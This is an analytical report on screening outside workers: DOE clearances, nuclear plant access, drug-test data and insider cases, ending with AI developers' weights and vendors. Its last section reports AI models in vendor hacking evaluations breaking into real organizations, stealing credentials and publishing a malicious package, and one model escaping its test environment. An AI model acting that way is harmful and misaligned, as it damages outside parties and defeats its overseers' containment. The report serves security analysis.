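The engineer fills out the Standard Form 86, the federal questionnaire for national security positions. She also supplies proof of citizenship, fingerprints and a negative drug test taken no more than 90 days before she signs the form. Once a federal employee approves the submission, it usually goes to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which conducts most of the government's background investigations. The FBI investigates people who need access to special access programs, which have tighter controls than other classified work.

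The agency sends its report to the department's personnel security office, where trained federal employees judge it against government-wide guidelines. If neither the report nor any other source raises a concern under those guidelines, the office must clear the contractor's employee. A plant's reviewing official has more freedom to refuse people.

If the office has a concern, it can send written questions, interview the applicant, obtain a credit report or ask counterintelligence staff about foreign connections. It can also arrange a mental health evaluation if the applicant consents. An applicant for a clearance might never take a psychological test, unlike a newcomer at a nuclear plant.

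A federal law known as the Bond Amendment bars people from holding a Q or an L if they have spent a year or more in prison for a crime, received a dishonorable discharge or been found mentally incompetent. The department can waive these three bars, but not the law's bar on current unlawful drug users and addicts. The NRC has no list of disqualifying convictions.

The order calls the final decision "an inherently governmental function". Contractors can help process cases, but they can't grant or continue a clearance. The department also doesn't share its security files with the applicant's employer, except for contractor staff who support the clearance program. An employer may therefore learn that the engineer has lost her clearance without learning why. This protects her privacy much better than the nuclear plants' system, in which the company that decides on access also reads the file.

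Having a federal official decide also removes the conflict of interest that a plant's reviewing official has, because the federal official gains nothing by approving the engineer early. For the same reason, the federal official has less incentive to decide quickly.

### Shortening the wait

A first clearance often takes months. The order sets no fixed deadline but requires the department to follow national timeliness mandates. The order also allows an applicant temporary access to start classified work during the investigation if waiting would seriously delay an essential project and no cleared person is available. A federal official must approve this in writing, and the personnel security office must refuse if the applicant's forms or existing file raise a concern. The department is more flexible here than nuclear plants, which can no longer give newcomers equivalent temporary access.

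The process can be much faster for a person who already holds a clearance. A Q or L clearance is valid throughout the department, so an engineer who transfers from one laboratory to another doesn't need a second investigation. Her new site only has to confirm her clearance and her need to know. If two offices have an interest in her, the department's databases record both, and an office that learns of a security concern has to notify the other.

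The department must also accept clearances and investigations from other federal agencies, with some exceptions. It doesn't have to accept a temporary clearance, or one that another agency has suspended or revoked, and it can also reconsider a case if new damaging information emerges. The personnel security office has five working days to decide, not counting time spent obtaining old records or making extra checks. Plants have no comparable duty to accept one another's screening.

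Someone who gave up a clearance less than 24 months ago can usually get it back without waiting for a new investigation if the last one is under seven years old. They must complete the questionnaire again and pass another drug test, and the office checks national databases. A nuclear plant would repeat far more of its checks after an absence that long. The department's rule is more convenient, but it relies on returning employees to describe a period, sometimes nearly two years, when nobody was monitoring them.

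### Watching people who hold a clearance

The government traditionally reinvestigated people every five to ten years. Under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, it is replacing this with continuous vetting, which uses automated searches of government and commercial records. Some searches run daily and others as rarely as once a year, according to a 2021 presentation by the department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security. Agencies can add their own information, such as security violations and data from monitoring users' activity on computer systems.

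If the search finds an arrest of someone with the engineer's name, the Department of Energy requires the office to make every reasonable effort to verify that the record is hers, and forbids it to act against her on unverified information alone. Continuous vetting searches more sources than the FBI's Rap Back service does, including commercial databases that can reveal financial problems.

Cleared people must also tell the department about their own foreign travel and other listed activities, and they have three working days to report any incident that might affect their clearance. They have the same duty if they learn something of this kind about a cleared colleague. The employer must report anyone it dismisses under unfavorable circumstances.

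A clearance ends when the job no longer requires it. The contractor has three working days to notify the department, which then has three more to withdraw the clearance. The contractor can cut off access to classified material sooner, and should, since an employee who resigns in anger could otherwise remain cleared for more than a week. An exception covers people whom the same contractor will rehire or reassign to cleared work within 90 days, but a worker who did short jobs for several companies couldn't rely on it.

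Withdrawal for this reason isn't a punishment and carries no right to a hearing. If the department has an unresolved concern about the person, it records the concern in its databases. Suppose a contractor moves the engineer to unclassified work while officials are still asking about her debts. She loses the clearance and the concern stays on file, but she may get no chance to address it until another employer applies for a clearance on her behalf.

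### The Human Reliability Program

The Department requires more than a Q clearance for some dangerous jobs. Its Human Reliability Program, under 10 CFR Part 712, covers people who work with nuclear explosives, have access to Category I material, or guard or transport either. They must hold a Q and requalify for the program every year.

The yearly review includes a supervisor's assessment, a medical assessment with a psychological evaluation, a management evaluation and a security review. Members also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. Even before continuous vetting, Department of Energy security specialists reviewed their files annually. A supervisor who doubts a member's reliability can remove the person from these duties immediately, before anyone decides whether the clearance should continue.

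The program resembles access authorization at a nuclear plant more than an ordinary clearance does, because it also looks for people who might become unstable or impaired. It is stricter than plant access authorization, which requires a psychological reassessment only every five years, even for staff in critical jobs. The program's yearly medical reviews would be hard to arrange for an outage crew, but the department has a fairly stable workforce and keeps the program small. Under the 2026 security order, contractors are to enroll only as many people as they need and review the list periodically.

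### Contesting a decision

If the Department of Energy can't resolve its doubts about someone, it has to use the procedure in 10 CFR Part 710. The regulation's *Scope* provision covers contractors' employees, consultants and job applicants as well as the department's own staff. In July 2024, the department's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2024) extended the regulation to people who need eligibility for a "sensitive position".

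The person receives a letter listing the department's concerns and can ask for a hearing. They may bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the department's witnesses. If the concern is alcohol, for example, an engineer might call her doctor and a colleague to testify that she has stopped drinking. An administrative judge then issues a written decision, which the person can appeal to a panel within the department. The guiding rule is to resolve doubts in favor of national security, so the person loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

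The judge is an attorney in the Department of Energy's Office of Hearings and Appeals, and so is independent of the office that raised the concern but not of the department. The judge must be a US citizen with a Q clearance. Another department attorney presents the case against the person. This hearing is still much closer than the plants' internal reviews to the government review that Judge Posner wanted for nuclear workers. The Office of Hearings and Appeals publishes its decisions without the person's name, so applicants and their lawyers can see how judges have treated similar debts, arrests or drinking problems.

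Unions have less influence over clearances than they do over access at nuclear plants. The department's order puts clearance decisions outside collective bargaining, so a union can't negotiate a right to have an arbitrator restore a clearance. Someone who loses a clearance can keep working for the contractor if it has a job that doesn't require one. After a denial or revocation, the person normally has to wait at least a year to become eligible again, whereas a worker whom one nuclear plant rejects can apply to another the next day.

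### Classified information at NRC-licensed companies

Some companies that the NRC regulates also hold classified information, for example about uranium enrichment. The NRC has its own Q and L authorizations for their staff under 10 CFR Part 25 (*Access Authorization*). It treats these as separate from permission to enter a reactor site, and its *NRC Personnel Security Program* (2004) listed clearances and unescorted access to nuclear power facilities as different decisions.

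The companies themselves need facility clearances, and 10 CFR Part 95 sets the rules for protecting the classified information they hold. They must also follow the government-wide industrial security rules in 32 CFR Part 117, known as the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual. According to the NRC, the two sets of rules overlap and sometimes conflict. Its June 2026 proposal would align Part 95 with Part 117 by deleting eight duplicate sections and replacing much of the rest with references to Part 117. Companies would no longer have to resubmit their security procedures every five years or keep monthly logs of security events. They would have to report any actual or suspected loss of classified information within an hour and follow up in writing within 48 hours.

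The NRC estimates that this part of the proposal would affect 20 organizations and save them a total of two hours of paperwork a year. It wouldn't change who investigates or clears their employees.

### The two systems compared

| | Nuclear plant access | Department of Energy clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Preventing sabotage | Protecting secrets and nuclear material |
| Who investigates | Licensees, contractors and screening companies; the FBI supplies criminal records | Federal investigators, after the employer's own checks |
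| Who decides | The licensee's reviewing official | A trained federal employee |
| Citizenship | Open to foreign citizens | US citizens only, with narrow exceptions |
| Speed for newcomers | Often weeks | Often months, with temporary access in urgent cases |
| Use elsewhere | Other plants may rely on the screening | Valid across the department; other agencies' clearances usually accepted |
| Appeal | Internal company review; arbitration for some union members | Hearing before an administrative judge, then an appeal panel |

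Most of these differences follow from the two systems' purposes. A clearance chiefly protects classified information and nuclear material from spies and thieves, while plant access screening chiefly guards against sabotage. The department therefore asks about foreign contacts and travel, and can consult counterintelligence staff. Plant screening has no comparable step and concentrates on behavior, so a calm, sober engineer who sells documents to a foreign government could do well in its tests. A loyal citizen with a violent temper, however, might get through much of a clearance investigation.

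The distinction isn't absolute, because the Human Reliability Program screens for instability as well as disloyalty, and the Department of Energy has a separate process for contractor staff who need access to its buildings or computer networks but not to secrets. These staff must pass a background investigation to get the standard federal identity card for unescorted or network access. The department must refuse the card if it has a reasonable basis to believe the person will corrupt or destroy federal computer systems. Foreign citizens can qualify after living in the United States for three years, and some can get a more limited local badge sooner. Anyone refused can appeal to a panel of three department employees.

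The plants' system is more practical for outage work. A licensee can admit a Canadian welder for five weeks and restore a returning worker's access within days, which would be hard under a system built around citizenship and long federal investigations. The department's system is fairer to the people it rejects and depends less on their employers' honesty. A plant could adopt some of its features, such as an outside hearing, without making welders wait for a federal investigation.

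## How well does the screening of outside workers work?

Drug and alcohol tests caught 951 outside workers at US nuclear sites in 2021. It is much harder to tell whether screening would catch someone who meant to sabotage a reactor. Very few people have tried to sabotage one, and plant operators never learn what the applicants they turn away would have done inside.

### Drug and alcohol tests

Plants report their test results to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) every year, which makes testing the best-measured part of screening. The NRC's *Fitness for Duty Program Performance and Trends and Regulatory Updates* (2022), a slide presentation, gives draft 2021 results for each group of workers. "Positive" includes people who refused a test or tampered with a sample.

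| Reason for the test | Licensee employees: tests | Positive | Outside workers: tests | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 7,825 | 46 (0.59%) | 55,219 | 687 (1.24%) |
| Random | 28,575 | 79 (0.28%) | 16,953 | 195 (1.15%) |
| For cause, such as suspicious behavior | 69 | 7 (10.14%) | 191 | 32 (16.75%) |
| After a safety or security event | 75 | 0 | 285 | 3 (1.05%) |
| Follow-up of earlier problems | 2,284 | 17 (0.74%) | 2,732 | 34 (1.24%) |
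| Total | 38,828 | 149 (0.38%) | 75,380 | 951 (1.26%) |

Outside workers took two-thirds of the tests and accounted for 86 percent of the positives. In its June 2026 proposal, the NRC puts their positive rate at two to three times that of licensee employees, based on about 35 years of data. That range fits the pre-access results for 2021 but is too low for random testing, where the outside workers' rate was at least four times as high in every year from 2017 to 2021. The random results matter more for security, because everyone who takes a random test already has access.

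The difference has also grown. In 1990, 0.56 percent of outside workers' random tests were positive, compared with 0.28 percent for licensee employees. By 2021 the outside workers' rate had doubled, while the employees' rate was the same as in 1990.

Outside workers who have passed the pre-access test fail random tests almost as often as applicants fail the pre-access test (1.15 percent compared with 1.24 percent). Among licensee employees, the random rate is about half the pre-access rate. *Performance Monitoring Program* (Condon, Mirick and colleagues, 2022), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study for the NRC, compared the two kinds of test across all sites from 2016 to 2019. It found significantly lower failure rates in random testing and concluded that pre-access tests help keep unreliable people out. They surely do, but for outside workers the difference had nearly disappeared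 by 2021. The 1.24 percent probably also understates drug use among applicants, since some can stop using drugs in time for a scheduled test.

As a rough calculation for one outage, suppose 1,400 outside workers all take a pre-access test and then spend 36 days on site. At the 2021 rates, about 17 would fail the pre-access test. Random testing at 50 percent a year would test about 70 of the others during the outage and probably catch one or none. If the plant instead tested the whole crew on one day without warning, about 16 would fail. The real number would vary a lot from plant to plant. In 2021, 26 sites had no positive random tests among outside workers, while a few had rates above 2 percent.

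Coworkers and supervisors don't make up for this. In 2021, plants ordered only 260 for-cause tests, of which 39 were positive, while random testing produced 274 positives. People who report suspicious behavior are right fairly often, since 15 percent of for-cause tests were positive, compared with 0.6 percent of random ones. But most of the drug and alcohol use that plants detected among people with access came to light without anyone reporting it. Some of those people may have shown no signs at work, but this is still a reason to doubt that coworkers would notice someone quietly planning sabotage.

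The laboratories make mistakes too. Plants send them disguised samples with known contents, and according to the NRC these reveal unsatisfactory work every year, including failures to detect drugs. Many plants use the same few laboratories, so one laboratory's error can affect screening at all of them.

### What a failed test means

A failed drug test is weak evidence that someone would sabotage a plant. In 2021, marijuana accounted for about half of the violations among outside workers and 43 percent of those among employees. A person can test positive for it days after using it at home. Alcohol accounted for 12 percent of the violations among outside workers and 41 percent of those among employees. More than a third of the alcohol violations in both groups combined involved levels below the ordinary limit, and counted as violations because the person had already been at work for an hour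 or more.

When the NRC first required these tests in 1989, it reasoned that people who break drug laws may also ignore safety procedures. This is plausible for careless workers, who can do serious damage. It applies much less to a spy or saboteur, who has good reason to stay sober and follow the rules until the attack.

Nuclear workers seem to fail these tests about as often as other workers in safety-sensitive jobs. *Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data* found similar positive rates at nuclear plants and in the testing programs of US Department of Transportation agencies, though outside workers at the plants had substantially higher positive rates on random tests. The industry's background checks and psychological assessments therefore haven't produced a workforce that fails noticeably less often.

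### Attempts to cheat

Cheating on a test is stronger evidence that a worker is untrustworthy than a positive result is, because the worker is deliberately deceiving the people who decide on access. The penalty for cheating is permanent loss of unescorted access.

Sites reported 1,174 violations and 293 attempts to cheat in 2025, according to a presentation by NRC officials cited in *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026). The NRC's yearly totals include cheating, so the 293 attempts are probably among the 1,174 violations and make up about a quarter of them. The NRC's earlier slides show more attempts in every year from 2016 to 2019, with a peak of 307, although Moltzen calls 293 a record.

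Outside workers made 1,181 of the 1,215 attempts to cheat on the tests that Condon and colleagues counted from 2016 to 2019. Per test taken, outside workers tried to cheat about 16 times as often as licensee employees. Most attempts came at the pre-access test, but 220 were by outside workers who already had access and were taking random tests.

However, 684 of the 1,181 attempts (58 percent) took place at two sites where companies were building new reactors, V.C. Summer in South Carolina and Vogtle in Georgia. All the other sites combined averaged about 124 attempts a year, or fewer than two per site. The national figure for those years is therefore a poor guide to how outage crews behave at operating plants.

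The 2025 total is more worrying because both new Vogtle reactors were running by then, so most of the 293 attempts probably occurred at existing plants. That would be more than twice those plants' earlier average. Work to restart closed reactors may account for some of the increase. Better detection may also have contributed, because the NRC tightened its rules on suspicious samples in 2022, and a plant that catches more cheating will report more even if cheating has not become more common. A plant that reports no attempts may have missed them.

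Condon and colleagues also sorted the attempts by job:

| Job | Attempts to cheat, 2016–2019 |
|---|---|
| General facility maintenance | 832 |
| Other | 224 |
| Facility support | 70 |
| Safety-significant maintenance | 43 |
| Security | 14 |
| Supervisor | 14 |
| Engineering, radiation protection and remaining jobs | 18 |
| Licensed reactor operator | 0 |

They classed about 26 percent of the attempts as coming from high-risk jobs, meaning every category except general maintenance and facility support. But that share includes the 224 attempts under "other", which could cover almost any job. Without them, it falls to 7 percent. Plants seem to have changed how they label people since then. In the NRC's later figures, attempts under "other" dropped from 124 in 2016 to 6 in 2021, while those under general maintenance rose from 158 to 219.

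These are counts rather than rates because plants don't report how many people work in each job. General maintenance may top the list partly because it employs so many outside workers. A low-risk job title isn't always reassuring, since a laborer in general maintenance may still enter the protected area unescorted, and what that person can reach there matters more than the title.

### Cutting random tests for employees

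The June 2026 proposal would reduce the annual random testing rate from 50 to 25 percent for most licensee employees. Reactor operators, security staff, the people who run the testing program and supervisors of safety or security work would stay at 50 percent. Contractors and vendors would also stay at 50 percent, as Pillsbury notes. The NRC justifies the difference on the grounds that employees test positive much less often and very rarely cheat.

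Concentrating tests on the group that fails more often makes sense. Moltzen reports that the change would eliminate about 12,600 tests a year. If 0.28 percent of those tests would have been positive, as in 2021, plants would miss about 35 violations a year, or 3 percent of the 2025 total. This estimate doesn't account for weaker deterrence. Employees would expect a random test about once every four years instead of once every two, and some might take more risks.

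New York State objected that the "NRC has not provided a substantive analysis to support its proposal" and wants a comprehensive study of the effects first. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, whose members include plant employees, has also criticized the changes.

New York has a point, because employees' positive rates may be low partly because they are tested often. The NRC can't assume that the rate would stay low with half as many tests. Plants had to test at a rate of 100 percent a year until the NRC halved the testing rate in 1994, and employees' positive rate was 0.28 percent in both 1990 and 2021, which favors the NRC's view. But outside workers' positive rate doubled over the same three decades, and so much else changed in that time that neither comparison proves much.

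A licensed operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee took a random drug test on July 17, 2025, according to Moltzen. He performed reactor duties two days later, and on July 28 the laboratory reported cocaine well above the limit. No supervisor had identified a reason to test him. The case shows that random tests can find drug use that supervisors miss, but also that someone can go on working while the plant waits for a result. Under the proposal, operators would still be tested at the 50 percent rate.

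The proposal might even increase testing of outside workers. The present rule requires random tests equal to 50 percent of everyone in the program, but not of each group. Condon and colleagues found that many sites tested outside workers, the group with more violations, at rates of only 30 to 49 percent, while the overall rate stayed at or above 50 percent. If the final rule makes 50 percent a separate minimum for contractors and vendors, these sites would have to test them more. The NRC should make that separate minimum explicit, whatever it decides about employees.

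### What inspectors found

Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) check whether plants follow the screening rules. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* records 162 security inspections in 2025, which produced 64 findings. Sixty-one of the findings were at power plants and three were at the two facilities that process highly enriched uranium. One inspection can cover several subjects, so there were more completed reviews than inspections.

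| Subject, power plants only | Reviews completed | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Access authorization | 12 | 2 |
| Access control | 53 | 3 |
| Fitness for duty | 12 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | 26 | 41 |
| All security subjects | 285 | 61 |

Access control, which governs entry to a plant's site and protected areas, looks good on these numbers, with one finding for every 18 reviews. Access authorization had one for every six. Cybersecurity was far worse and has produced the most findings every year since its regular inspections began in 2022. At the two fuel facilities, inspectors completed only two reviews of access control and found three violations, all minor.

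The NRC rated 59 of the 61 plant findings as having very low security significance. The other two were serious enough for stronger enforcement, but the details are secret, so the public can't tell whether either involved screening or an outside worker. The secrecy is reasonable because a description of a weakness could help an attacker.

Findings fell by 48 percent from 2024, and the agency lists access control among the areas with significant reductions. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that plants improved. A lapse in government funding paused routine inspections from October 1 to November 12, although the total number of inspections fell only 10 percent. More importantly, new guidance in June 2025 limited inspectors to the minimum number of samples in each inspection unless a plant performed poorly, and inspectors who check fewer files usually find fewer errors.

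Even a perfect inspection record would show only that a plant had done the required checks. The NRC tests guards directly, with mock attackers who try to reach vital equipment. In 2025 it judged 30 of 33 of these exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. The report describes no similar test of screening, such as sending a plant an applicant with an invented work history to see whether investigators notice. A few such tests each year would give better evidence of how well screening works than another review of completed forms.

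Some known errors came to light through other agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2022 slides describe several cases, identified with the Department of Homeland Security, in which licensees failed to properly verify foreign nationals' immigration status and gave unescorted access to people whose visas didn't allow them to work in the United States. These workers weren't necessarily dangerous, but the licensees had gotten a basic fact about them wrong.

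### Four insider cases

Cases from the United States, Belgium and South Africa give some idea of which checks might stop a hostile insider.

Sharif Mobley, an American from New Jersey, worked for contractors as a laborer at several US plants between 2002 and 2008, often during outages. He passed the plants' background checks. He later moved to Yemen, where the authorities detained him in 2010 in a roundup of suspected al-Qaeda members. No public evidence shows that he harmed a plant or gave anyone information about one.

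Another employment or credit check would probably have made no difference, because these checks are meant to reveal dishonesty, debt and past misconduct, not political beliefs. A watchlist check could have identified him only if the government already suspected him. If he expressed violent views at the plants, his coworkers were the most likely to hear them. The case shows that someone later suspected of terrorism can pass the screening repeatedly, but not that he was dangerous when he passed it.

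At the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium, a technician who inspected welds for a contractor passed an official security check in 2009 and had access to secure areas for about three years. In 2012 he left for Syria to join jihadist fighters, and he reportedly died there. The 2009 check couldn't have revealed anything that happened later. Continuing checks would have had a better chance, particularly if the police had told the plant about any known links between its workers and extremist groups. An arrest-notification service such as Rap Back would have helped only if the police had arrested him.

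In August 2014, somebody at Doel deliberately drained the lubricating oil from the turbine of the plant's fourth reactor. The turbine overheated and was seriously damaged, and the reactor was out of service for months. No radiation was released, because the turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The technician had left two years earlier, so he wasn't responsible. Investigators suspected an insider but never publicly identified one, so we can't say whether the saboteur was an employee or an outside worker, or what better screening would have found. A rule against working alone near the equipment might have prevented the damage in either case, unless the second person was also involved.

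The bombing of South Africa's Koeberg plant in December 1982 is the clearest case of sabotage by someone with authorized access. Rodney Wilkinson had worked on the plant's construction and taken building plans to the African National Congress (ANC), which was then fighting the apartheid government. At the ANC's request, he went back, got another job at the site and planted four bombs. Nobody died, and the reactors had not started, but the explosions caused heavy damage and a long delay.

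Wilkinson resembled the returning workers whom US plants now clear with shortened checks. He had worked at the plant before and had apparently left without raising alarm, so longer reference checks might only have confirmed that he was a satisfactory worker. A search at the gate was a better defense against him because he had to bring in explosives, and US plants now screen everyone for them. The saboteur at Doel needed nothing from outside, so a search would not have helped there.

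All four cases are failures or possible failures, which makes them a biased sample. A plant that rejects a would-be bomber for listing a false employer on his history form may never learn what he intended. The cases therefore can't show how often screening succeeds, but they can show how it might fail, and they suggest that checks of a person's past are weak against recent recruitment or radicalization.

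The absence of attacks is also poor evidence that screening works. If outside workers sabotaged a US plant once every three and a third years on average, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of a decade without an attack, so ten years without one can't rule out even a fairly alarming rate. And if the true rate is very low, the reason might be that screening works, that it deters people from applying, or that hardly anybody wants to attack a nuclear plant. To separate these explanations, researchers would need similar plants without screening, and nobody should create such plants.

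### The dispute over loosening the rules

The June 2026 proposal has revived an argument about how much protection is enough when attacks are so rare. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh, quoted in Nuclear News, said the old rules reflect past threats and technologies. He said the new approach focuses on credible risks and "eliminating unnecessary burden without compromising security".

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit group that has long criticized nuclear security, disagrees. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the group argues that the plan would let owners greatly weaken their defenses "simply to save reactor owners money", and warns of attacks that could cause meltdowns and widespread contamination.

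The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* also argues that the rules before the 2001 attacks had fallen well behind the threat. Al-Qaeda had considered striking a nuclear plant near New York, and decided against it partly because it wrongly believed that the airspace was protected. This is rare evidence of deterrence. It also shows how little a regulator can learn from an absence of attacks, because the NRC could not have known that this false belief had helped protect the plant.

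Inspections are part of the same dispute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is merging its 11 routine security inspection procedures into four. Separate changes to its wider reactor inspection program will reduce direct inspection effort by 38 percent. After 2028, the NRC plans to observe one mock attack that the plant runs, instead of running the exercises itself. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, compares the plant-run exercise to a "professional wrestling match" and objects that plant managers would have a conflict of interest. The NRC replies that the merged inspections concentrate on the most significant security operations, and that specialists will still examine samples of access control and fitness for duty.

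Lyman's objection is strong, because a plant that designs its own test has an obvious reason to avoid scenarios it would fail. Fewer independent inspections, fewer samples and the proposal's longer audit intervals would each make it harder to notice if another change was a mistake.

The evidence on screening doesn't fully support either side. The Union of Concerned Scientists can't show that ending repeat credit checks or lengthening the intervals between criminal checks would let in a saboteur, and the NRC can't show from so few attacks that these checks are unnecessary. The NRC could at least publish how often the checks have led plants to withdraw access, and how many of those cases coworkers or self-reports had already revealed.

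The NRC could also lower the random testing rate at some plants before others. If the share of employees testing positive then rose at the first group but not at the second, the NRC would have evidence that the tests had been deterring substance use, and it could restore the old rate before the remaining plants lowered theirs.

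## Which outsiders can reach an AI developer's weights, and how are they screened?

Few outsiders need an AI developer's model weights, but many work on the machines that hold them, and even more can use the model without access to the weights. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI, promise background checks on contractors who could reach unreleased weights. Two more detailed documents, a US government guideline and an industry standard, are still drafts. Two incidents in 2026 involved vendors that apparently could only use a model, and the promised checks don't clearly cover such vendors.

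### Weights, machines and use

A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Someone who can reach a machine that holds the weights may still have to get past encryption and access controls to copy them, but can also tamper with the machine. The developer can cut off someone who can only send the model requests and read its answers.

Someone who can use a model but not copy its weights can still do harm. A model that is good at hacking is dangerous in the wrong hands. An attacker can also send a model many requests and train a cheaper imitation on the answers, which is called distillation. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists distillation among the threats that AI data centers must detect.

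The table sorts outsiders by the closest access they would normally have. Contracts vary, so a particular firm may have more or less.

| Outsiders | Closest usual access | What a disloyal one might do |
|---|---|---|
| Partners that host a model | The weights, in storage the partner runs | Copy the files |
| Cloud provider administrators | Machines that hold the weights, by remote login | Read storage or memory, if encryption doesn't prevent it |
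| Data center technicians | The same machines, by hand | Remove a drive or attach a device |
| Construction crews | The building, usually before the weights arrive | Hide a device or weaken a barrier |
| Hardware and software suppliers | Parts and code inside the machines | Build in a secret way of getting in |
| Outside evaluators | Use of the model, sometimes with a view of its internal workings | Misuse the model or share a login |
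| Data-labeling firms | Use of the model, or only its training data | Corrupt the data or leak unreleased answers |
| Staffing firms | Whatever the job requires | Anything an employee in that job could do |

Cloud administrators can have more power over a server than the developer that rents it. Guo and Tomlinson describe the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart and repair a server remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system and can change how the machine starts up, so security software that the developer installs might miss an administrator's tampering.

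The main technical defense is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. If it works, the people who run the data center can't read the weights their machines are processing. But a technician at the rack could attempt a physical attack, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that the protection sold today isn't designed to resist one.

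Technicians are also hard to keep out. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Data centers therefore need repairs all year, whereas nuclear plants bring in most of their outside workers in two seasons.

Suppliers can do damage without sending anyone to the site. In December 2022, attackers got malicious code into PyTorch, a widely used AI software framework, through another package it depended on. Screening a supplier's programmers guards against a disloyal employee, but it doesn't stop an outsider from adding malicious code to a package the programmers trust.

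Even an evaluator who can only use a model may be able to do things with it that no paying customer can, because finding out what the model can do at its worst may require a version with few safeguards. Under the EU code, developers should provide such a version where appropriate, along with technical details such as the model's internal activations. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, ran one test with the developers' filters against hacking requests switched off by the institute itself, according to EDRM (2026).

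### One fault, four developers

In May 2026, a mistake at one evaluation vendor let models from four developers attack real computer systems. The vendor, Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), is a Tel Aviv security-testing company that runs simulated environments in which AI models try to hack a target. Some of its test machines had a live internet connection, although the test instructions told the models they had no internet access.

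| Developer | What its models did | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compromised real organizations in three incidents | End of July |
| OpenAI | Broke into a website with the same name as the test target | By August 7 |
| Meta | Hacked an outside company's service | First week of August |
| Google | Broke into three companies' systems | September 18 |

Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Anthropic's models mostly used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. In one incident, however, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 real systems. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that the models also stole login credentials.

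In their explanations, none of the developers accused an Irregular employee of acting in bad faith. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with the vendor, and OpenAI blamed a misconfigured test environment. Irregular wrote that it had "unintentionally" made internet access available, according to CyberScoop. A criminal record check or a psychological test would not have caught this configuration failure. Somebody might have caught it with a much simpler check, by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine before each test and stopping if the connection succeeded.

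The incident at Irregular also differed from two others that became public around the same time. OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the AI Security Institute's test, the institute had deliberately turned on internet access. At Irregular, the models didn't have to escape because the connection was already open.

Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 evaluation runs and found six, across three incidents, in which its models had reached outside systems, according to ComplexDiscovery. An auditor who picked 1,000 runs at random would have had a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six, so a routine spot check of a vendor's work would probably have missed the problem.

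Irregular later said it had told the affected developers in late July, about two months after the incidents. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's review or Irregular's notice came first. The developers then went public one at a time. On August 7, when three had done so, Martin asked Irregular whether any other clients were affected, and a spokesperson declined to "go into further details". According to its later account, Irregular had already notified the relevant developers by then, presumably including Google.

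Irregular confirmed that all four developers' cases had the same cause only after Google's disclosure in September. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the shared cause, a badly configured test environment, makes this mainly a problem of managing a supplier. Four developers separately losing control of their models would have been evidence about the models. For seven weeks, anyone else who used Irregular had to judge the risk from an incomplete list of cases. Nuclear plants, by contrast, must pass on damaging information about a shared worker the same day.

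The case also shows how much the developers depend on the same few specialists. *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (Semafor, 2026) describes Irregular as a startup that top AI companies trust to evaluate their most advanced systems. Thiergart and colleagues thank Irregular's chief technology officer, among others, for help with their security standard. Such expertise is a good reason to hire a vendor, but it didn't prevent a basic mistake, which affected four developers at once because they shared the vendor.

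Irregular said it was writing a paper on how to run such tests safely. The paper should help, but a developer could also control the network connection, so that a vendor's mistake alone couldn't put a model online.

### A contractor's login

The other incident is closer to the insider problem. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public and offered only to selected testers because it was so good at hacking. A small group in a private online chat reportedly began using it the same day.

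Bloomberg first reported the story on April 21. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor doing evaluation work for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) and The Next Web report, slightly more cautiously, that the contractor's involvement was part of the explanation. The group had kept using the model regularly, though reportedly not for hacking.

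These accounts all rest on Bloomberg's reporting, but it was well supported. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, and saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", but it had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

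The group seems to have had access to the model but not to its weights. That was still serious, since Anthropic was holding the model back because of what people might do with it. If the reports are right, the group used it for two weeks before the story broke.

A background check on the contractor would probably have found nothing, because people who show a secret model to their friends needn't have debts, a criminal record or any wish to do harm. Training might have discouraged the contractor, but technical limits would have been more reliable. Without knowing anything about a contractor's character, a developer can, for example, tie each login to one device and investigate any account that several people seem to be using.

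### What the EU code requires

The EU code has the clearest published commitment on screening outside staff. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign must run background checks on "employees and contractors" who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. Someone who manages passwords for the storage system therefore needs a check even if they never open the files.

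The code doesn't specify what a background check must include or how often to repeat it. One developer could interview references and check ten years of employment history, while another ran a single criminal record search, and both could say they had complied. The NRC's rule for nuclear plants, by comparison, lists each required check and, in most cases, how far back it must go.

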